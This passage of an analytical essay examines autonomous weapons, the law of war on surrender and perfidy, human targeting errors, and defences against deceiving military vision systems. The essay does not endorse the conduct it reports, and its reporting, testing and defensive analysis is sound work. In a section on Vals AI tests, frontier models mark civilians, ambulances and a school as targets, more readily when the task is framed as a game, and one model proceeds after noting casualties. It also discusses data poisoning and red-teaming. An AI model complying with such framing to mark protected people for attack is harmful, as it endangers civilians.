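| Hold fire until there is a hostile act | The machine spares a protected person | An attacker gets the first move |

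If the machine always holds fire when it detects a white flag, the enemy can drive a convoy past it by putting a white sheet on every truck. If it ignores flags, it will attack people whom Article 41 protects, and soldiers who might have surrendered will have a reason to fight on. Honouring only sincere flags would avoid both problems, but the machine would have to tell them from fakes, and attackers can copy a white flag as easily as they copied raised hands at the checkpoint.

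Holding fire until there is a hostile act comes closest to what the treaty requires. The decision then depends on the man's visible behaviour rather than his hidden purpose, but a deceiver can act first. That may get a human guard killed, whereas on an empty road an unmanned weapon risks only its own destruction. According to Trabucco and Heller's summary in *Beyond the Ban*, the roboticist Ron Arkin uses this difference to argue that a machine without an instinct for self-preservation can keep collecting information about a target even at the risk of being destroyed. That advantage shrinks if the machine is guarding a barracks full of sleeping soldiers.

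The machine would still have to recognise a hostile act. A man who reaches into his coat may want a grenade or his papers. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) considers how drones could recognise wounded and surrendering people in camera images, and points out that the software would have to tell them from soldiers waiting in ambush, though both may be lying still on the ground. One of its proposals is to put a radio tag in every handheld weapon, so that an attacking system would spare anyone without a tag. This would replace a difficult judgement with a simple signal, but a soldier could protect himself by taking the tag out of his rifle.

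### The case against machine judgement

An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without further human input once someone has activated it. The ICRC wants states to rule out using such weapons against people. Its reason, quoted by Trabucco and Heller, is that protecting civilians and soldiers who are out of the fight requires humans to make "highly contextual, conduct-, intent- and causality-related legal assessments."

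This argument depends on the premises that the law requires such assessments and that machines cannot make them. The rules on direct participation support the first premise, although they concern the purpose of an act more than anyone's private intentions. The second premise needs separate evidence, and critics have defended it in different ways.

Noel Sharkey, also a roboticist, argues that a weapon's sensors may identify a human but "could not tell us much else". This has become less true, since the leading models of 2026 can describe clothes, objects and actions, even unusual ones. But it still holds for some thermal images, such as the one from Kotlyne.

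Sharkey adds that the law contains no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code. The law defines civilians by exclusion, which makes the definition hard to code. Software that learns from examples doesn't need a written definition, but the people labelling its footage would still have to know who in it was a civilian.

He also argues that distinction requires battlefield awareness and common sense, and that giving these to a machine may be "computationally intractable". A person could recognise that insurgents were burying their dead, where a machine might detect only a group of enemy fighters. Progress since then has weakened the claim that this is intractable, but in the October 2026 test described earlier, even GPT-6 Astra got most questions about intentions and beliefs wrong.

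The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) that because it is wrong to attack people who have surrendered, a weapon that can't reliably recognise surrender risks doing wrong whenever its targets have a chance to surrender. This doesn't justify banning all such weapons, because the objection applies mainly to those that operate for long periods after a person has released them. If a weapon strikes seconds after launch, its targets have almost no time to surrender, and the same would be true of an ordinary shell.

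Laura Nolan, a software engineer and member of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, told a House of Lords committee in 2023 that it is "absolutely impossible" for a machine to judge *proportionality*, the rule against attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage they offer. Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions, Lords told* reports her reasoning that judging proportionality requires knowing the strategic value of an attack, but a weapon in the field has only images and calculations, which do not contain that value.

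If Nolan is right, better vision will not solve the problem. A commander could supply the missing value before launch, by deciding how much harm to civilians would be justified by destroying a particular tank. Nolan would presumably reply, as she also told the committee, that autonomous weapons make it hard for commanders to control when and where an attack happens. The weapon might find the tank an hour later, after the battle had moved on and the tank no longer mattered. Her objection is therefore much stronger against a weapon that searches a province all day than against one that searches a single field for five minutes.

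During the same session, Taniel Yusef, a researcher at Cambridge, described an algorithm that had labelled a cat as a dog. A peer who had recently mistaken a dog for a cat objected that people make such errors too. "You didn't shoot it," Yusef replied. That answer fits the peer's mistake, but soldiers do shoot people they have misidentified.

### Asking less of the machine

In *AI in Weapons*, Scholz and Galliott propose software that can only stop a strike, never choose a target. People order the strike, and the weapon aborts it if the software detects an unexpected protected symbol (such as a red cross), protected place (such as a hospital) or basic sign of surrender.

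This design's errors are less dangerous. If the software misses a red cross, the strike goes ahead, as it would have without the software. If it reports a red cross that isn't there, the army wastes a missile. This assumes that people still check their targets as carefully as they would without the software, rather than relying on it to catch mistakes.

Scholz and Galliott address perfidy by requiring that the sign be unexpected. If the enemy paints a red cross on an ammunition store, analysts can ask the Red Cross whether the site is genuine, and set the weapon to disregard the symbol if it isn't. People have then judged the enemy's purpose before launch. But they can't do this for a white flag raised while the missile is in the air. The weapon would have to honour every such flag, including false ones, and the army would lose a missile each time.

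Armies can also limit where a weapon operates and what it attacks. In 2021 the ICRC recommended using autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature and only where there are no civilians, with further limits on the area and duration of an attack. An example from Trabucco and Heller helps explain the limit on targets. To spare a civilian truck full of building supplies, an attacker has to recognise a vehicle, then a truck, then a civilian truck, and finally that its load is for civilian buildings and is not ammunition. Limiting a weapon to attacking tanks removes the need to identify a truck's load.

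A weapon that attacks only tanks in an empty desert avoids most questions about purpose. A tank's crew could still climb out and surrender, and the weapon could still be wasted on an inflatable tank, though destroying one breaks no law. Limiting a weapon's targets and location in this way is a good answer to much of the case against machine judgement in some wars, but it would give little help to an army whose enemy fights on foot among villages.

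### Mistakes that people make

Critics measure machines against human judgement, which has a poor record. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties. In some, commanders had decided that the target was worth the harm to civilians, but the vast majority came from human error. Attackers missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for fighters, sometimes because they read hostile intent into innocent behaviour.

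In 2015, a US aircraft attacked a legally protected hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, although the hospital was on the military's no-strike list. Software that compared the aim point with that list, as Scholz and Galliott suggest, might have stopped the attack.

Trabucco and Heller report that human misidentification caused nearly half of the civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan. They describe experiments in which people with a gun to use were more likely to see other people's objects as guns. In one of their scenarios, a soldier sees women cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where the enemy has attacked before. The soldier's fear, tiredness and expectation of an enemy could all make a sickle look like a rifle.

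In the drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, US forces mistook the purpose of what they saw a man doing. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and US forces expected another attack. They had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla and followed one by drone for about eight hours. They watched the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, and other men load containers into it, and concluded that he was preparing a bomb. He worked for an American aid organisation, and the New York Times later found that the containers held water. A missile killed him and nine other people, seven of whom were children.

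Ahmadi drove, stopped, met people and loaded containers, and the observers could have labelled every one of these actions correctly. They also had hours of video and knew about recent events, which would usually help an observer infer a purpose. Here, knowing about those events made them strongly expect an attack, and they interpreted ordinary errands to fit that expectation. The US Air Force's inspector general found no violation of the law of war and attributed the strike to errors in carrying it out, confirmation bias and poor communication.

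These cases do not show that a machine would do better. A model given the same intelligence about a white Corolla might have drawn the same conclusion. Software that looked only for protected symbols and signs of surrender would have found neither, because Ahmadi's car had no red cross and he didn't know anyone was about to attack him. Arkin expects machines not to ignore evidence that conflicts with their expectations, but the models that invented visual details to match lies in strategy games had a similar weakness.

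Counts of fatal mistakes also leave out the times when soldiers correctly held their fire, so they give no error rate to compare with a machine's. Trabucco and Heller found no systematic comparison of people and autonomous weapons on the same legal tasks. They think machines will eventually do better in at least some situations, which is reasonable but has not yet been shown.

### The school in Minab

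On 28 February 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, a US strike hit a girls' school in Minab, southern Iran, next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. Iran says the strike killed at least 168 people, most of them schoolchildren, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). The Washington Post reported that the school was on a US target list.

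RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* attributes the strike to human error, apparently faulty historical data, though AI tools were almost certainly involved at some stage. *An AI Military Gap Opens Between the U.S. and Everyone Else* cites a report by the news site Semafor that human reviewers missed subtle changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Neither account is an official finding.

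If they are right, the mistake was about what people used a building for. Under the law, an attacker who is unsure whether a school is civilian must presume that it is. But this applies only when there is doubt, and an outdated database that lists the building as military gives no reason for any. Scholz and Galliott's software would also fail if it relied on the same database to identify protected places.

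### Fourteen models and a synthetic battlefield

In November 2026, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, published *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, which describes its tests of 14 models from eight developers. The company's researchers built a three-dimensional scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, soldiers, civilians, journalists, medics and ambulances. They placed almost 200 camera views in the scene and asked the models to mark targets in images from three kinds of drone.

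*AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half of the AI models in a study marked targets at the first request, and almost all did so when told the task was a game. The models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated.

It would be easy to conclude that the models cannot tell an ambulance from a tank, but Vals AI did not measure the accuracy of their targeting or its compliance with the law of war. A model could mark an ambulance for several reasons:

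- It fails to recognise the ambulance.
- It recognises the ambulance but treats "target" as meaning anything of interest.
- It recognises the ambulance as protected and marks it anyway.

A model that recognises what is in a picture and complies anyway has not failed at vision. Another of Vals AI's tests gives some evidence that models may do this. Models reported whether people were visible from a drone, and after a positive report they saw images of the resulting strike. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, continued with the task after reasoning that "this looks like a scene with casualties — that's fine, just report".

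The researchers also gave models real satellite images of Minab from 2024 and 2025, before the strike. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports how often four of the models marked the school in 32 trials per condition.

| Model | Ordinary request | Task presented as a game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 28% |
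| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 34% |

Claude's two scores differ by a single trial, while the scores of the three OpenAI models changed much more. The wording probably affected what the models were willing to mark rather than how well they perceived the scene, because the models and the location were the same. The results therefore seem to be better evidence about willingness to comply than about ability to see. To separate the two, researchers could ask each model to describe the people and buildings in an image before asking it to mark targets.

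The drone tests have other limits as evidence about real weapons. Most of the drone scenes were computer-generated, and the researchers did not ask the models to decide whether to strike. EconoTimes also reports that Vals AI considers general-purpose models too slow, and too demanding of computing power, to choose targets live on a drone. An army could instead use them to label battlefield footage and train a smaller system on the labels. If the labels marked ambulances as targets, the smaller system could learn to attack them.

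### Autonomy in use in 2026

Much of the AI that armies used for targeting in 2026 helped people choose what to strike. In Iran, the US military's Maven Smart System combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The system also suggested which unit should strike a target and how. Shoker and Dorsey report that language models helped identify and prioritise targets, and that the United States credits its AI systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day. People still made the final decision, but at that pace they may have reviewed the targets only briefly.

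Shoker and Dorsey add that AI companies' safety tests do not cover compliance with the law of war. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) raises the broader concern that armies are adopting AI faster than anyone is testing it.

Some drones in Ukraine handle more of the attack themselves. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes onboard software that recognises military equipment and locks on to it from an average of one kilometre away in combat, and up to two in good conditions. It also reports that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. An operator can still approve the target before the drone completes the attack, so these functions do not in themselves remove the human decision.

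Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a Ukrainian test near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. Ten drones reportedly cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI, and killed Russian soldiers without human approval. The claim, which became public in June 2026, comes only from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. Ukraine has not confirmed it and officially says it does not field systems that can select and attack targets without human involvement.

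According to Small Wars Journal, this would be the first publicly reported case of fully autonomous weapons attacking people in combat. That is debatable, because a UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator. The panel did not clearly establish whether those drones had killed anyone or had attacked autonomously.

Such reports are hard to check because a drone that cuts its communications may leave no video or operator's log. Kokhanovskyy's claim is plausible, since the separate functions it requires already exist, but one developer's word is weak evidence that the attack happened. Even if it did, the report does not show how the software distinguished soldiers from civilians, or whether it could have recognised a man with his hands up.

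## Defences against deception and what they cost

A deceiver can hide from a vision system, give it something false to detect, or let it detect accurately what is there while misleading the people who rely on its output. No single defence works against all three, and a defence that catches more deceivers often flags more harmless people.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people pass a checkpoint and 10 of them are hostile. A vision system flags 95% of the hostile people and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. On average it flags 9.5 hostile people and about 200 harmless ones, so fewer than 5% of the people it flags are hostile. For half of them to be hostile, the system could wrongly flag only about one harmless person in 1,050, roughly a twentieth of its current rate.

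Suppose the attackers find a disguise that cuts detection to 50%. The system then flags 5 hostile people and the same 200 harmless ones, so the hostile share of alarms falls to about 2.4%. The number of attackers who pass without an alarm rises from 0.5 to 5, but the total number of alarms drops only from 209 to 205. The guards would hardly notice that drop, so they would have no reason to think anyone was deceiving the system.

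### Combining sensors

A mannequin that fools an ordinary camera may not fool a thermal one, because it gives off no body heat. But if the army uses both cameras, it needs a rule for when they disagree. In the table, the invented checkpoint also has a thermal camera, which is as accurate as the ordinary one and makes errors independently of it.

| Rule | Hostile people flagged | Harmless people flagged | Hostile share | Hostile people flagged if a disguise halves the chance of detection by the ordinary camera |
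|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera only | 9.5 | 200 | 4.5% | about 5 |
| Flag if both agree | 9.0 | 4 | 69% | about 4.5 |
| Flag if either does | 10.0 | 396 | 2.5% | 9.7 |

Requiring both sensors to agree removes nearly all the false alarms and defeats any decoy that fools only one sensor, but an attacker can then avoid detection by hiding from just one. If either sensor can raise the alarm, hiding is much harder, but a cheap decoy works again and there are twice as many false alarms as with one sensor. A better system would treat disagreement between the sensors as evidence, since something that looks like a man but is as cold as the ground is probably a dummy.

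Real sensors also make some of the same mistakes. A farmer with a long tool on his shoulder may look like a rifleman in both ordinary and thermal images. If the thermal camera also flagged half of the harmless people whom the ordinary camera flagged, 8% of the people flagged under the strict rule would be hostile, not 69%.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) requires the attacking team to consider effects on more than one sensor. The test vehicles are a ground vehicle with cameras and lidar and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. Extra sensors do little against staged behaviour such as the 1991 landing rehearsals off Kuwait, which used real troops.

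### Training on known tricks

Engineers can add examples of decoys, stripes and computed patterns to the training data. This works best against changes in appearance that they have already seen. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compares 11 defences against computed patterns and provides a large set of patterned images for improving them. It leaves patterns printed on clothes or cars to future work, so its results are weaker evidence of how well these defences would work against a soldier in a patterned shirt.

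Training data goes out of date even when nobody is trying to deceive the software. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, reports that the US military used Maven's vision software to monitor refugees in Ukraine. The software had learned from images of Afghanistan and was not useful until its developers added satellite images of Ukraine. In *Sensing the Threat* (2026), Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the US agency that interprets satellite imagery, warns that models trained on fixed data can quickly become obsolete as adversaries modify their equipment and use deception. She adds that secrecy rules often keep the newest images from the developers who need them for retraining.

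Frequent retraining also gives the enemy a new opportunity for *data poisoning*, which means tampering with training data so that the model learns a mistake, such as labelling civilian vehicles as military targets. An army that retrains every week on footage from the front therefore has to check that footage for tampering every week.

### Declining to answer

A system can also report that it doesn't recognise something and leave the decision to a person. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by the military sensor maker Hensoldt and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, illustrates this with an imaginary submarine. The submarine's classifier chooses among 20 ship types, and it scores a nearby vessel 28% for "training ship", which counts as civilian, and 20% for "patrol boat", which is military.

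The civilian score is higher, but the system shows the officer that the classification is uncertain instead of labelling the vessel civilian. It also highlights the parts of the picture that led to each score. The officer zooms in on the part that led to the military score and recognises a whaling harpoon. The vessel is a whaler, and the officer dives to avoid a collision.

The scores come from a real picture that the researchers chose to illustrate the point, so they don't show how often such a system would detect its own uncertainty. Declining works only when something is unfamiliar or ambiguous to the model. It might have helped against the Marines' fir tree, if the detector had registered anything there, but it would not help against an attacker with raised hands, because the model would find the gesture familiar and unambiguous.

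Someone also has to examine each case the system refuses to classify. If the checkpoint system declined to classify 3% of the 10,000 people, the guards would have 300 cases to examine on top of the 209 alarms. An enemy could add to their work by continually sending harmless but unusual things down the road.

### Adding history and outside information

Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB's second scenario is set at a military camp. An aircraft watches several square kilometres around it from so high up that people are only specks. The software can track the specks and compare their paths with what is normal for the area. It classifies one group as people on foot with high confidence, but gives similar scores to "playing" and "running" and a lower one to "digging". So the officer points a close-up camera at them and sees children playing. A second camera shows armed men in a truck that has just turned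 towards the camp.

The officer may also have heard information on the radio that the software lacks, and can overrule it. This defence is the most direct answer to the problem of purpose, because it supplies evidence a short clip leaves out. For the soldier on the road, that could be a week of footage or a report from a neighbour. As with the submarine, Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB present a design rather than a trial, and Hensoldt has an interest in selling the sensors.

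A record of someone's earlier actions can also mislead, as it did before the 2021 Kabul strike. More context helps only if the people using it are willing to change their minds.

### Probing

*Probing* means doing something that people with different purposes are likely to react to differently, as Maurin's unit did with its radio call from Kotlyne. It can work even against staged behaviour, because the enemy may not have prepared a reaction. For example, the pursuers who suspect an ambush could stop following the soldier. He will probably keep walking if he is going to the well, but he may slow down or let them catch sight of him again if he is leading them somewhere.

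At the checkpoint, the guards could tell all 209 flagged people to stop and open their coats. Suppose that 90% of the harmless people but only 5% of the attackers comply, as with the earlier order to lift their shirts.

| | Harmless | Hostile | Hostile share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open their coats | 180 | 0.5 | 0.3% |
| Do not | 20 | 9 | 31% |

One order reduces the number of people who need closer attention from 209 to 29. More than two-thirds of those 29 are harmless, so the result justifies another check but not opening fire.

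Unlike cameras, probes take time, reveal that someone is watching, and may put a guard within reach of a bomb. Drones offer few ways to question people, and if one flies low to see who runs, a frightened farmer may run as fast as a soldier. If guards repeat a probe, attackers will learn the expected answer. The evidence from war is also limited to a single case, Kotlyne.

### Paying people to cheat

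An army can pay a *red team*, a group with permission to attack a system as an adversary would, to look for weaknesses before its enemy does. The Squad X Marines showed how quickly people can find a weakness when their task is to win. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* announces a programme, SABER, to build a red team for battlefield AI. It says researchers have mostly tested attacks in tidier conditions than those on a battlefield, so the risks in actual operations "remain largely unknown".

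SABER gives its red team different amounts of information about the target system, to find out how much inside knowledge matters. The programme should last about two years, according to AFCEA, a defence electronics association. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract for one participant, which is little compared with the cost of fielding a weapon that an enemy can defeat with a cardboard box.

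A system that resists every trick in a test can still be deceived. As with the decals on the model vehicles, a run of failures rules out only success rates above a certain level, and a trick that fails 100 times in a row could still work almost 3% of the time. The test also doesn't cover tricks that nobody tried. An army would therefore learn more by paying for each new trick that works than by paying for a fixed list of tests.

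The attacks DARPA lists, such as poisoned data and computed patterns, mostly make a model's output wrong. To test for staged behaviour, a red team would have to act out a false purpose in front of the whole unit, including its human operators, and record what the operators decided. If the red team scored only the labels, the soldier's stroll would count as a success for the software, because the label would be correct.

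### People who trust the machine too much, or too little

Often the last defence is a person who checks the software's output. That person may show *automation bias*, which means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. They may act on a wrong output, or fail to act because the machine gave no alarm. People also make the opposite mistake and reject output that is correct. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the answer.

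*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) provides striking evidence that people trust AI too much. Participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

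| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Online, people whom the robot contradicted gave final answers that were right less than half the time. They had been told that the robot could make mistakes, but they never found out whether it was right. They were not soldiers, and the researchers did not intend the memory task to resemble real targeting.

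Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), but this made almost no difference to the civilians.

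Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% right in practice rounds against 52% for the civilians. The civilians were close to guessing, so they had better reason to take advice.

Other research is similarly mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks like those in their own jobs. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that time pressure makes the bias worse, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes findings in both directions.

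### The Australian experiment

Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, tested labels of the kind a vision system would put on a gunner's screen. In 2024, with funding from the Australian Army, they had 81 trainee officers each watch 12 clips of about 20 seconds and imagine operating a remote-controlled gun to protect colleagues 500 metres away. In the scenario, civilians in the area also carried weapons, and the officers were under orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

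In one set of clips, a person dressed as a soldier or a civilian came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Each clip had a correct label, an incorrect label or none. Shooting someone who produced a rifle or gun counted as correct, as did sparing someone with a camera or phone. The labels had no effect on the first 54 trainees, who saw clear footage, so the researchers darkened and blurred the clips for another 27.

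The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round. Trainees were right 77.6% of the time with clear footage and 69.4% with poor footage. What the person was holding mattered far more. In the study's statistical model, the chance of a correct decision in clear footage was 94% when a figure in military clothing held a rifle. When he held the camera, which had an unusual shape, the chance fell to 32%, and to 20% in poor footage. Most trainees would therefore have shot the man with the camera, and correct labels did not reliably prevent this.

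Labels may still matter. With only 27 people in the second round, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Half of the labels in the full set of clips were wrong, and many trainees said they stopped trusting the system after its first error. They also had plenty of time, and some felt no urgency. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend new tests with labels that are right 80% of the time, more pressure and less obvious hostile behaviour.

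These results may differ from Holbrook and colleagues' because the trainees could see the person on the screen and caught the software making mistakes, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory and no feedback. If this explanation is right, people rely on a machine most when they are least able to tell whether it is wrong, which is also when deception is most likely to work.

The study also defined "hostile intent" as the presence of a rifle or a gun, although the briefing had warned that civilians carried weapons. Even when a "rifle" label was correct, the trainees could not tell from it whether the owner was an attacker or a shepherd guarding his sheep.

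### A second opinion on the same picture

A reviewer who sees only the image given to the software can still catch errors that a person wouldn't make. He will recognise the whaling harpoon, the man in the garish shirt and the dummy with no face. He is much less useful when the image itself is misleading. A picture of an attacker with raised hands gives him no more evidence of the attacker's purpose than it gave the software, and the reviewer's agreement may make the software's report seem better supported than it is.

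He also sees only the cases that reach him. At the checkpoint, spending 20 seconds on each of the 209 alarms would take 70 minutes. Spending five minutes on each, perhaps enough to look at earlier footage or make a call, would take more than 17 hours. Because about 19 in 20 alarms are false, he may also come to expect the next one to be false.

Lavender is a system for identifying suspected members of armed groups. Human Rights Watch cites reporting by +972 Magazine that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each person it flagged and often checked only that the target was male. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably incorrect. Checking only that a target is male would provide almost no evidence of whether he is a fighter.

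A human reviewer adds most when he has different evidence from the vision system, time to use it, and authority to wait. This makes human review expensive, because the army has to pay for a radio operator and a second camera as well as the reviewer, and it also delays decisions.

### Three proposals for testing and certification

Proposals from 2026 differ on whether armies should test such systems before using them or improve them in use. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the US Congress to require certification before the military awards a contract. Each system would come with a document listing its training data, known failures, and the places and missions for which it is not certified. The group also wants people to have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders.

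The case for five seconds rests partly on a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. The group argues that people need about three seconds to understand a situation even minimally, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. But it also argues that a window of ten seconds or less made human control meaningless when American Patriot missiles hit friendly aircraft in Iraq. In five seconds, an operator might notice a white flag but would not be able to find out whether the surrender was sincere.

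Human Rights Watch wants states to stop using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until they have safeguards, including meaningful human control and reliable systems. It also wants them to develop common practices for testing. It argues that even good tests would give only a partial picture, because engineers often can't explain how a model reached its output, and data from one war may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. It objects to armies completing the testing on the battlefield.

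Pierson thinks the United States has plenty of oversight but too few working systems. She wants to field systems first and then improve them with real mission data. Software would scan all imagery by default, and analysts would concentrate on "meaning, intent, and consequence". She still wants standards, including shared benchmarks, checks across different sensors, and rules for handling confidence scores and errors.

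Her division of labour suits software that can label actions but not recognise their purposes, though it depends heavily on the first scan. If a disguise cuts detection to 50%, analysts never see half of the attackers. In the checkpoint example, people would have to examine about 2,000 unflagged passers-by to find one attacker the software had missed.

The hardest disagreement is about updates. Pierson argues that approval should cover retraining from the start, because approval processes freeze a model while the enemy adapts. But a certificate for January's model is weak evidence about the version that engineers retrain in June. If they retrain it to recognise striped trucks, it may also start to flag striped delivery vans. Human Rights Watch would object if such an error were discovered only in combat.

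An army could reduce the conflict by certifying the updating process and repeating a set of tests on every new version, using both old tricks and some that the developers have never seen. This would take time and money at every update, and an urgent fix might have to wait while soldiers faced the trick it was meant to stop. The certificate could also list the deceptions the red team had tried, so that a commander could check whether anyone had tested the system against false surrenders before relying on it at a checkpoint.
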